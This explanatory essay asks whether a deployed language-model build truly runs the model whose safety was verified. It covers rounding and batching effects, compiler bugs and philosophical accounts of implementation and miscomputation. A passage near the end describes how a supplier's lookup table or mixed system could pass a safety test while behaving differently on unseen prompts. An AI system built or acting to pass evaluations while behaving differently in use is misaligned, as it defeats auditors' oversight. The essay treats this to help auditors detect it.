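# When a Physical Machine Implements the Model Whose Alignment Was Verified

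## The model that was verified and the machine that runs it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on a very large amount of writing. Before releasing a model, developers and outside evaluators gather evidence that it is safe, for example by measuring its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. They do this on a particular computer with particular software. The public then uses the model under the same name on other computers with other software, often with the weights rounded to save memory.

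The *abstract model* is the mathematical function defined by the network's architecture and weights, independent of any machine. The *reference build* is the version that produced the safety evidence, running on particular software and hardware. The *deployed build* is the version that people use, with its own number format, software and chips. Developers usually treat the two builds as the same model. Whether this is justified depends on how each build computes its output from the weights.

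### From the weights to the text

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is a model with about eight billion weights that Meta released for anyone to download. Its weights at the end of training are stored in a file called a checkpoint. The model comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a number. Further training would change the weights and so produce a new abstract model. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, would also produce a new abstract model, even if the copy had a similar name.

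Each weight is stored in a number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. FP16 uses 10 of its bits for the number's digits and BF16 only 7, which leaves BF16 more room for very large and very small values. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss of precision with the value 1.00012. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1.0. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits still, often 8 or 4. This makes it harder to say which model is running, because most of the weights change slightly while the model's name stays the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) groups quantization with compilation and format conversion as steps that can produce a new file with the old identity but different numerical behaviour.

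Compilation translates the network into instructions for a particular kind of chip, and compilers have bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a latent fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, for almost two weeks. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three families of chips, and the fault got through even though the company holds them to what it calls "strict equivalence standards".

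The compiled code runs inside an inference engine, the software that loads the model and produces its outputs. vLLM is a widely used engine. The engine gathers requests from many users into a batch. For each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, it calls a kernel, a short program written for the chip. Several kernels can do the same multiplication, and they may add the terms in different orders.

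The chip also affects the arithmetic. On Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the choice of kernel depends partly on the chip's generation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the matrix units also cut off intermediate digits in ways that vary between generations and are not officially documented. A driver update can change the arithmetic too. Analog hardware, which represents numbers with physical quantities such as currents instead of digits, would change it much more.

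More software surrounds all this. A template wraps the user's question, a setting limits the length of the answer, and filters called guardrails may block or rewrite the answer before anyone reads it. Testing the bare model does not test the guardrails, or vice versa. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical stack of 48 open-source projects, from data collection to serving, and counted about 392 million lines of code.

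### How rounding can change a word

The network does not output words. For every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Llama's case) it computes a score, the logit. The engine turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At T = 1 the engine draws a token at random according to these probabilities. As T falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit, and engines treat T = 0 as an instruction simply to take that token, a method known as greedy decoding. The chosen token joins the text, the network reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats. One changed token therefore changes the input to every later step.

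The same prompt often gives different answers on different machines because of how computers add numbers, even with greedy decoding, which involves no chance.

Each of Llama's logits is a sum of 4,096 products, and the numbers in those products come from earlier sums of the same kind. Computers do these sums in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a limited string of digits with an exponent, like scientific notation. Every result is rounded to fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a decimal example with room for three digits, in which the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4 and the computer rounds it to 1250.

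Real formats have more digits and the same problem. Double precision, a 64-bit format, can represent every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992. Just above that point the representable numbers lie two apart, so 2^53 + 1 falls into a gap. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the gap for a small example, on a machine that rounds down:

- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, from left to right: the addition gives 2^53 + 1, which rounds down to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 leaves **0**.
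- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, from left to right: the subtraction gives exactly 0. Adding 1 gives **1**.

In ordinary arithmetic both expressions equal 1. The machine followed its rules exactly in both calculations. If it had rounded up, the upper line would have come to 2. The result depends on the number format as well as the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision (FP32) and 1 in double.

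Longer sums have more possible answers. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in ten thousand random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

The order of addition varies because a chip splits a long sum among many cores and then combines the partial sums, and the split depends on the kernel, the chip and the batch size. Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation that users see in language models to the batch size. Other people's traffic determines how many requests the engine processes together, which changes the split and therefore the rounding. A common explanation instead blames cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU and got results identical in every bit.

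*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that these differences are typically a few units in the last stored digit, and that the highest logit usually stays the highest. But when two logits are nearly tied, such small differences can change which one is highest. Yuan and colleagues show an example in which two BF16 runs of the same question diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead of nearly six percentage points in the first run corresponds, by the formula above, to a gap of only about 0.125 between the logits. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size the whole lead is a single rounding step.

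The same experiment shows how much such flips can affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model trained to reason at length had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in BF16, and zero in FP32. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.92 points, which is less than one problem in a set of thirty. Long chains of reasoning have many more places where a near-tie can resolve differently.

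### The function, the program and the chip

"The model" can therefore refer to three different things. The *abstract model* is mathematics, with no location, speed or rounding. The *program* is the full set of instructions, including the number format and the order of operations. The *physical process* is what happens in a particular chip while the program runs. Philosophers of computing often draw finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes six levels, from someone's intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to physical execution. For a neural network, the upper levels contain rather little, since nobody writes down in advance what the weights should compute.

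Usage varies, which causes some of the confusion. Hahnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, reserves "program" for the mathematical object and uses "code" for what sends signals through a device. Szász and colleagues write f for the network as pure mathematics and r for the same network in a deployment environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software optimizations and order of operations. In general, r(x) differs from f(x), even when the machine can store the input x exactly. If the order of operations changes from run to run, r(x) is a set of possible outputs.

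The gap between f and r is mathematical, so someone who knew the environment completely could, in principle, work out r by hand. The chip can also depart from r because a memory cell flips or a circuit overheats, and nobody can tell that this has happened by calculating from the program alone.

Even if the chip never fails, there is still the question of what must be true of a physical object for it to perform a computation defined by a mathematical formalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation when the system runs it. Like a calculator, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and a good account of implementation should explain why the calculator computes and the rock presumably does not.

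### What "verified" can mean

People call a model verified on the strength of quite different kinds of evidence, and the evidence belongs to different objects.

One kind is a proof about a function. The standard example is robustness in a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. Given an input x* that the network puts in class c, the verifier tries to prove that for every input x within a distance δ of x*, the score f_c(x) that the network's function f gives to class c is at least as high as the score of any other class. A successful proof establishes this about f for infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody will ever try.

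Another kind is a measured rate on test prompts. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) reports how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests on three software backends, as judged by another language model. Such a rate doesn't establish with certainty how the model will respond to prompts outside the test. It also depends on more than the weights. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model a set of school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Three different rules for finding the final answer in the text gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37% on the same outputs. Safety scores can also vary for the same weights. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the inference engine shifted the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts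 designed to defeat a model's refusals, by 8.9 percentage points.

Evidence may also come from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses them to compute a score meant to reveal whether someone has altered a model's safety training, and it treats a score below 2.0 as critical. Dolphin-2.9 scored 1.32 with both 16-bit and 4-bit weights, so in that case the rounding did not change the finding. The method itself is less well established, with 71% accuracy in a cross-validation over only 14 models.

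An evaluator can only get test rates and activation findings by running the model, so they are already facts about a machine. The reference build produced the refusals, so no philosophical argument is needed to connect the refusal rate to that build. An argument is needed to extend these results to the deployed build, which may round and batch differently and sit behind different filters.

A proof concerns a function, so it may not establish anything about a machine, even the verifier's own. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof could never guarantee a machine's performance. Deduction can establish the properties of algorithms because they are logical structures, but Fetzer held that it cannot do so for programs, which are causal models of those structures.

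Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument applies only to someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists prove theorems about idealized planets and use those theorems to predict where real planets will be. Proofs about software also rest on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and each assumption needs support. The engineers behind seL4, an operating-system core with a full formal proof, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, and whether the interface does what they intended.

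Paulson seems right about this, and Fetzer's point survives in a weaker form: the theorem holds of the machine *if* the machine carries out the program. For neural networks, even this conditional claim is too strong. Szász and colleagues say that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of bounds the output of f, whereas a machine that is working correctly computes r. The chip can therefore run its program without error and still not be covered by the theorem.

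An auditor who has evidence about one version of a model but has to approve another needs to determine whether the machine runs the verified model and whether it still has the verified property.

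## When a physical system counts as running a computation

An obvious answer is that a machine runs a computation when its physical changes match the computation's steps. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account, and it goes back to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into two conditions:

- There is a mapping, meaning a rule that assigns computational states to the system's physical states.
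- Whenever the system is in a physical state that maps onto s1, and the computation's next step is s1 → s2, the system goes into a physical state that maps onto s2.

For a computer chip, the mapping might assign 0 to all voltages near zero and 1 to all voltages near 3 volts. The mapping has to group voltages somehow, because a voltage can take any value in a range while the computation needs only a 0 and a 1. But the account puts no limits on the grouping, and Putnam later showed that, as a result, a great many physical systems count as running the same computation.

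### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a finite list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states and alternates between them: A → B → A → B. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, gives a short version of the argument, in which a rock runs this automaton:

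1. The rock is an open system, so light, heat and gravity reach it from outside.
2. Some of these influences act as clocks that never return to the same reading. The rock is therefore never in exactly the same total physical state twice, if "total" covers every particle in it.
3. Take four successive intervals. Let r1 be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first interval, and define r2, r3 and r4 in the same way for the others. By step 2, the four sets don't overlap.
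4. Map "r1 or r3" to A, and "r2 or r4" to B.

| Interval | Rock's physical state | Grouped as | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | r1 or r3 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | r2 or r4 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | r1 or r3 | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | r2 or r4 | B |

Whenever the rock was in a state that maps onto A, it went into one that maps onto B, and vice versa. Both conditions of the simple mapping account hold. The steps used no special fact about the rock, and they work for other automata too. Mapping r1 to A, "r2 or r4" to B, and r3 to C gives A → B → C → B over the same four minutes.

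It is hard to say why the "or" in these groupings seems illegitimate. Sprevak points out that legitimate physical properties also group together very different microscopic states. Many microscopic states give the rock the same thermal energy, and the same state of a desktop computer can consist of signals in different components.

John Searle made a similar claim less formally. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because so many molecules were moving in the wall that some pattern of movement had to match the program's structure. Searle never showed such a pattern, but Putnam's construction supplies one.

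In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel reduces the argument to its mathematics. If a system has at least as many physical states as the computation has formal ones, one can pair each formal state with a different physical state and then define the physical "transitions" by copying the formal ones. The only fact about the world this uses is the number of states, which is too little to predict anything. Whichever path a robot takes across an obstacle course, some path-finding program would have taken the same path, and on this account the robot was running that program, so its route can be explained only after the robot has taken it.

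Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If his argument is right, that theory implies that rocks have minds. The statement "this server runs the verified model" would also be uninformative to an auditor, because it would be equally true of the rack that holds the server.

### States that the rock never entered

The best-known reply comes from Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Putnam had matched the rock to a trace, the sequence of states on one particular run, but an automaton's rules also cover runs that didn't happen. If the automaton has two further states, C and D, with the rule C → D, nothing in the rock corresponds to C, because the rock went through only A and B. Even the transitions that did occur were accidental. If the afternoon had been slightly warmer, the rock would have drifted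 through different microscopic states, which Putnam's mapping doesn't cover.

Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition. The mapping must cover every state of the automaton, and it must be true of every rule P → Q that if the system were in a state that maps onto P, however it got there, it would go into a state that maps onto Q. Philosophers call such conditionals counterfactuals. In Sprevak's example, an adding machine meets this requirement only if it would also have correctly answered sums that nobody entered.

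Many philosophers thought that this disposed of the rock. Chalmers then showed that it doesn't, with a construction that needs two extra parts. One is a clock, a part that reliably steps through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it. Write [i, j] for clock reading i and dial position j, and take an automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. The mapping is:

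- With the dial at 1: [1,1] is A, [2,1] is B, [3,1] is A, and so on.
- With the dial at 2: [1,2] is C, [2,2] is D, [3,2] is C, and so on.

The dial stayed at 1 during the actual run. But if it had been at 2, the system would have gone through C and D in the right order, so every counterfactual is true. Clocks and dials are also easy to add, since a wristwatch inside the rock would provide both.

Chalmers argues that the problem comes from using an automaton without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so a physical system needs very little structure to implement it. Real computations respond to inputs, with rules of the form (input, state) → (new state, output). A clock does not implement these rules because it runs the same way whatever the input is.

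Even when an automaton takes inputs, a physical system can count as implementing it too easily. If the system has a memory that records every input, each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and one can map that state to whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers proves that any system with such a memory and a dial implements *every* automaton that shares its input-output behaviour. For example, suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, while another checks exhaustively whether the number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. With the memory and dial attached, the first machine counts as running the prime checker.

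That result is much weaker than Putnam's, since it excludes rocks and walls, which don't have the right outputs. It still means the definition can't distinguish a machine that works out its answers from one that looks them up.

### Separate parts that interact

Chalmers's solution is to describe computations in a format that keeps their internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], and each component has a rule that gives its next value from the current values of the components and the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another according to the rules.

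For example, an automaton might have two components, S1 and S2, that can each be 0 or 1. The next S1 is the current S2. The next S2 is 1 if the current S1 and S2 differ, and 0 if they are the same. Starting from [0,1], the automaton goes to [1,1], then to [1,0], and back to [0,1]. It never visits [0,0], but a system that implements it must still behave correctly in that state. If someone put the left region into the condition it had when S1 was 0, and the right region into the condition it had when S2 was 0, the system would have to stay at [0,0]. The two halves of a rock have no tendency to respond to each other in this way.

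Neural networks fit the format well. The components are the weights and activations, and each activation depends on particular weights and earlier activations. A machine that implements such an automaton must reproduce the network's organization as well as its outputs.

A system could still cheat in principle if, at each step, every component recorded the full previous state of all the components, because a mapping could be read into the records later. With n components, each record becomes n times as long at every step, so with three components it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no system that could physically exist would qualify this way, but concedes that a perfect definition would exclude such systems even in principle. One suggestion is to require a single uniform mechanism behind each rule rather than a collection of unrelated causes,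 though Chalmers leaves the details open.

Sprevak raises three objections to this account.

One problem with the combinatorial-state automaton format is that two machines could satisfy the same description and still work differently in ways that matter to computer scientists. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head that follows instructions and a tape that holds data, and the head moves along the tape one square at a time. When the machine is rewritten as a combinatorial-state automaton, the head and the tape become entries in one long list, and any entry can affect any other in a single step. One could mark the entries as "data" or "control", but other kinds of computer would need other markings, and most of what distinguishes one kind from another would end up in the markings rather than in the automaton itself.

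Another objection is that if the mapping is a relation between a physical thing and a mathematical one, then mathematical objects seem to have to exist, which is controversial. This metaphysical question applies equally to measuring a table in centimetres, so it gives an auditor no special reason to worry.

The most serious objection is that requiring separate regions doesn't block Putnam's argument. Suppose we choose n neighbouring regions of a rock. Each is an open system, so by Putnam's argument each implements any automaton. If we also use a convenient mapping to treat whatever happens at the borders as the regions' inputs and outputs to one another, the rock as a whole appears to implement a combinatorial-state automaton with n components. Sprevak adds that it isn't hard to extend this to the counterfactuals, but doesn't carry out the extension, which is the difficult part. The regions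 would seem to need records of one another to respond correctly to every combination of neighbours' states, including combinations that never occurred, and these records would grow as in the example above. The objection therefore works against requiring separate regions alone, but is much less convincing if the counterfactuals are required too.

The components need some kind of causal independence, so that one can vary while the others stay as they are. Sprevak is right that "a separate region for each component" is the wrong way to state this condition. AM radio carries many signals through the same space at different frequencies. Ordinary computers move data around in memory while they work and keep track of it with pointers, as Chalmers acknowledges. Nobody has defined causal independence in a way that covers every case, but for a given chip, engineers know which circuits hold which bits.

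### One circuit, several computations

Even if these conditions exclude rocks and walls, they don't always single out one computation. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a circuit with two inputs whose output falls into three voltage ranges. Whether it computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one input is 1) depends on which voltages count as 0 and which count as 1.

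| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| One below 2.5, one from 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Both from 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| One below 2.5, one above 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| One from 2.5 to 5, one above 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
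| Both above 5 | 5 to 10 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| **Gate** | | **AND** | **OR** |

Both readings group neighbouring voltages, hold for inputs that nobody has tried, and apply to the same physical parts, so neither relies on a trick with "or" states. Shagrir also describes a circuit that computes AND on either reading. In a chain of four that alternates the two kinds, the circuits compute AND, AND, AND, AND with the line at 5 volts and AND, OR, AND, OR with the line at 2.5. Longer chains and networks of such circuits could run two large and quite different programs at once.

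Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations, as a computer can run two programs. It is still an objective question whether a given system implements a given automaton. Shagrir thinks multiple implementation is awkward for theories of the mind, because one brain might then have two minds. Matthias Scheutz has proposed taking the grouping of physical states from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, before asking what the system computes. Shagrir replies that a theory of the mind can't rely on a grouping that people chose for their own purposes, although computer scientists can and do. An auditor can too, by adopting the chip manufacturer's specification of which voltages count as 0 and 1.

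### What else computing might require

Other philosophers think that the right mapping is not enough, or that philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind of definition.

On Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing things such as strings of digits according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between portions of the string, so the same computation can run on electronic or mechanical parts. The rock doesn't count as computing because its parts have no functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the account also allows for malfunction, since a broken calculator has computed its sum wrongly, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed something else. The mechanistic account suits chips, because their makers gave every part a function. The function of a single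 weight in a neural network is less clear, because training set its value and no engineer assigned it a purpose.

Piccinini has also proposed a stricter mapping account with Neal Anderson. Its most important condition is that knowing the system's exact physical state must not reveal more about the course of the computation than knowing its computational state does. The rock fails this test because knowing that it is in r3 reveals that the automaton is in A for the second time, while knowing only that the automaton is in A doesn't reveal which time it is.

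On the *semantic account*, only states that represent something can be computational states. Critics usually object that computer scientists define computation without mentioning representation, and that representation is no easier to define. But what the symbols stand for can matter. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Both have the numerals "115" and "20" in memory, and both produce "15". In base 10, this is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, and the remainder should have been 5, so only the first machine finds remainders. What a language model's token numbers stand for also matters, because decoding the correct numbers with the wrong tokenizer would produce the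 wrong words.

Rescorla holds that a system implements a computational model when the model accurately describes it, and that no deeper definition is needed. In his elevator example, an architect asks an engineer for a machine that implements a four-state automaton, in which the door is open or closed and the elevator is on the first or second floor. The engineer builds a box that never moves, in which a red light turns on or off wherever the design called for a change of floor. The box has exactly the right pattern of causes, but the architect fires the engineer because the description included being on the second floor, which no pattern of causes inside a stationary box can satisfy.

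On this view, how a description applies to a machine depends on how people use descriptions of that type. Rescorla compares it to a recipe. The words "add salt" mean something only because English speakers use them in a certain way, but whether the cook added salt is still a matter of fact. Rescorla answers the complaint that this leaves implementation without a definition by saying that scientists have no such definition of a force or a virus either. That seems fair, but it doesn't help much in disputed cases. When a description mentions only abstract states, Rescorla uses the conditions that Chalmers and others proposed, and doesn't claim to have settled every version of Putnam's argument.

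Curtis-Trudel goes further and grants that Putnam may be right that every physical system implements every computation, but only relative to a labelling scheme, which is a way of grouping physical states and naming the groups. Counting is relative in a similar way. A pile of playing cards is 52 if one counts cards and 1 if one counts packs, and nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial. Putnam needed a new scheme for each automaton. If the scheme is kept fixed, one can check whether the rock does what the automaton prescribes next.

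For engineered machines, i.e. chips, this account is the most useful because it identifies the freedom to change the scheme as the source of the problem. Its drawback is that two people with different schemes can disagree about what a machine computes and both be right, so anyone who makes such a claim has to state their scheme.

### Which programs a universe runs

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning agents, encountered the same problem when studying agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Such an agent has to locate itself in that universe, so if it is a program, it needs a way to determine which programs the universe runs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory of this in late 2021, and Kosoy explains it in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

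Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* starts from joint hypotheses about what every program outputs and what physical state the universe is in. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about programs are "physically manifest". Very roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, if physics depended on the first digit of pi and on none of the others, the universe would be computing only the first digit, because changing the later digits would not change the physical state.

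An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some questions open without assigning odds. In this theory, the agent must be uncertain in this stronger sense about what a program will output, because otherwise it makes no sense to ask whether physics depends on the output. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform breaks down and more or less every program counts as always running, which is close to Putnam's conclusion about the rock.

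In its original form, the theory obeys a monotonicity principle, which means roughly that an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. People plainly have such preferences, for example about suffering. About a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and wrote that every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has since given new definitions that drop the requirement.

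Even with that repaired, the theory wouldn't be enough for an auditor, because it starts from a hypothesis about how the physical state depends on programs' outputs. For a particular server, that dependence is what the auditor is trying to find out. But the theory's central idea agrees with Chalmers's view that running a program means depending on it, in cases that didn't happen as well as in those that did.

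### Fixing the mapping before the run

Putnam chose an automaton, let the rock's history unfold, and drew the groups afterwards. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected to precisely this, on the grounds that whoever draws the groups does all the work and the rock does none. An auditor can rule it out by writing the mapping down before the machine runs. For a language model on a digital chip, the mapping has several layers:

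- from voltages to bits, according to the chip's design;
- from bits to numbers, according to the number format;
- from places in memory to particular weights and activations, according to the inference engine;
- from token numbers to text, according to the tokenizer.

All of these exist before the first prompt arrives, so nobody seriously doubts that a working server computes something definite. But Putnam's problem would return if even one layer were not fixed in advance. If a supplier could choose the tokenizer after seeing the output, they could make almost any sequence of token numbers read as a polite refusal.

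Once the mapping is fixed, the claim that a server runs a certain program implies predictions that the auditor can test on new prompts. The auditor can also change one stored weight and check whether the later activations change as the program prescribes. They should if the server is running the program, but they would not if it were only replaying answers.

Such a machine is easy to build. Suppose a safety test has 10,000 prompts, and someone stores each prompt in a table next to the reference build's answer. The table reproduces every answer on the test, so its refusal rate is identical to the reference build's, but it contains no neural network. The test results give no evidence of how it would respond to prompt 10,001, because its maker could have chosen any response.

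No table can cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 possible ten-token prompts, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real table therefore has gaps, and prompts that its maker didn't foresee will probably expose them. A mixed system, which behaves like the reference build on nearly all prompts and differently on a few, is harder to detect. If two builds give different answers to one prompt in a thousand, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing every difference. The calculation assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but people trying to get around a model's refusals will look for prompts that differ from the test set.

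## When an inexact or faulty machine still counts

The accounts of implementation described so far require a machine to match a computation, but real machines match imperfectly. On Chalmers's version, the machine must obey every rule of the computation. If one memory cell in a chip flips once a year, the chip breaks some of those rules, so on a strict reading it doesn't run its program at all, even in months when nothing goes wrong. In a passage Gandon quotes, Wittgenstein remarks that we talk about a machine as if its parts could move in only one way, and forget that they can bend, break off or melt.

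Saul Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that we assume what we are trying to explain when we allow for faults by requiring only that the machine would follow the rules *if it were working properly*.

### Multiplication and nultiplication

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of the lecture. Kripke was attacking the same theory of mind as Putnam, but the argument also applies to an ordinary calculator.

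A calculator's answers alone can't make it true that it computes multiplication, because it will give only finitely many answers before it wears out, and other functions agree with multiplication on all of them. Burgess describes one called nultiplication, which gives the product of two numbers if both are below N and zero otherwise, where N is a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever receive an input that large, so everything that calculators ever display fits both functions.

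Whether a machine has broken down depends on which function it should compute, so we can't show that a calculator multiplies by saying that it would multiply larger numbers if it had enough memory and never broke down. If a machine answers zero to an enormous input, it has malfunctioned as a multiplier but worked correctly as a nultiplier. Malfunctioning is therefore not a physical property of the machine, although malfunctioning as an implementation of program y arguably is, and someone has to specify y. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle, because identifying the function a machine computes requires idealizing its behaviour, which requires already knowing the function.

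The problem also arises with ordinary inputs. Suppose a deployed build with weights rounded to 4 bits answers a harmful request that the reference build declines. This is an error if we treat the deployed build as implementing the reference build's program, but not if we treat it as implementing the function that the rounded weights define. Both descriptions are true, so an engineer could not choose between them even by knowing every voltage in the chip.

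One reply is that multiplication is the simplest function that fits the answers. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal to divisions in nature. Burgess compares these to the planes along which a crystal splits, and finds the idea incredible. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that a very minor addition to the standard account of computing avoids the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Stabler among those who require the physical transitions to be lawful.

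Simplicity may well rule out nultiplication, which is contrived, but it doesn't rule out the function that the rounded weights define. That function is just as natural as the original and arguably simpler, since it takes a quarter as many bits to write down as one with 16-bit weights.

The more useful reply is that people design calculators to run particular algorithms, and the design supplies y. Kripke accepted this for machines but denied it for brains, which have no human designer, so his argument remains a problem for theories of the mind. The reply is harder to apply to a language model because several people decide what it computes. The developer trained one function, a supplier may have rounded it into another, and an operator chose the settings. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate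 what it computes, and leaves the question open. An auditor can settle it for cases where a supplier relies on the verified model's safety evidence, because the verified model is then the y against which to judge the supplier's machine.

### Errors of design and errors of functioning

Once y is settled, a machine can compute and get it wrong, which philosophers call miscomputation. Piccinini holds that any good account of physical computation has to explain how this is possible. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) lists the five kinds that Piccinini distinguishes, shown here with an example of each from a language model on a server.

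| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The design doesn't meet the designer's intentions | An engineer gives a circuit too few digits for the network's sums |
| The machine doesn't match the blueprint | The factory leaves a bad connection in one chip |
| The machine stops working as its makers built it | A memory cell flips during a run |
| The program is wrong | A compiler bug changes a calculation |
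| Someone uses the machine wrongly | An operator loads another model's tokenizer |

In *Miscomputation* (2013), Fresco and Primiero argue that malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. Following Alan Turing, they separate errors of functioning, in which a physical part fails, from errors of design, which people make. In the table, only the flipped memory cell is clearly an error of functioning. The difference affects the remedy, because replacing the chip fixes a flipped cell but not a compiler bug.

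Dewhurst denies that any of the five is really a miscomputation. Suppose an AND gate becomes too sensitive and starts to behave as an OR gate. The hardware has malfunctioned, but the gate now computes OR correctly. The philosopher Tucker distinguishes a machine's *proper function*, which comes from its design or history, from its *actual function*, which comes from its physical structure, and defines miscomputation as a mismatch between them. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation. Both would agree that the gate computes OR although its makers wanted AND, so they disagree largely about the word.

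An auditor needs to find the mismatch, whatever we call it. It can be easy to miss because AND and OR give the same output when both inputs are 0 or both are 1, so the altered gate is still right on half of its possible inputs.

All this assumes that a specification exists. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, point out that a trained network has none, because its function emerged from the training data. They therefore treat the data, the training process and the trained model as one system, and add errors of prediction, where the output doesn't match the truth, and errors of justification, where the output is right for a bad reason. For example, one classifier told wolves from dogs by the background of the picture, because many of the wolves in its training data stood in snow. Buda and colleagues suggest checking whether the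 distance between a model's outputs and some correct reference stays below a threshold. The reference is hard to choose, since the training data, the real world and the designer's intentions may conflict.

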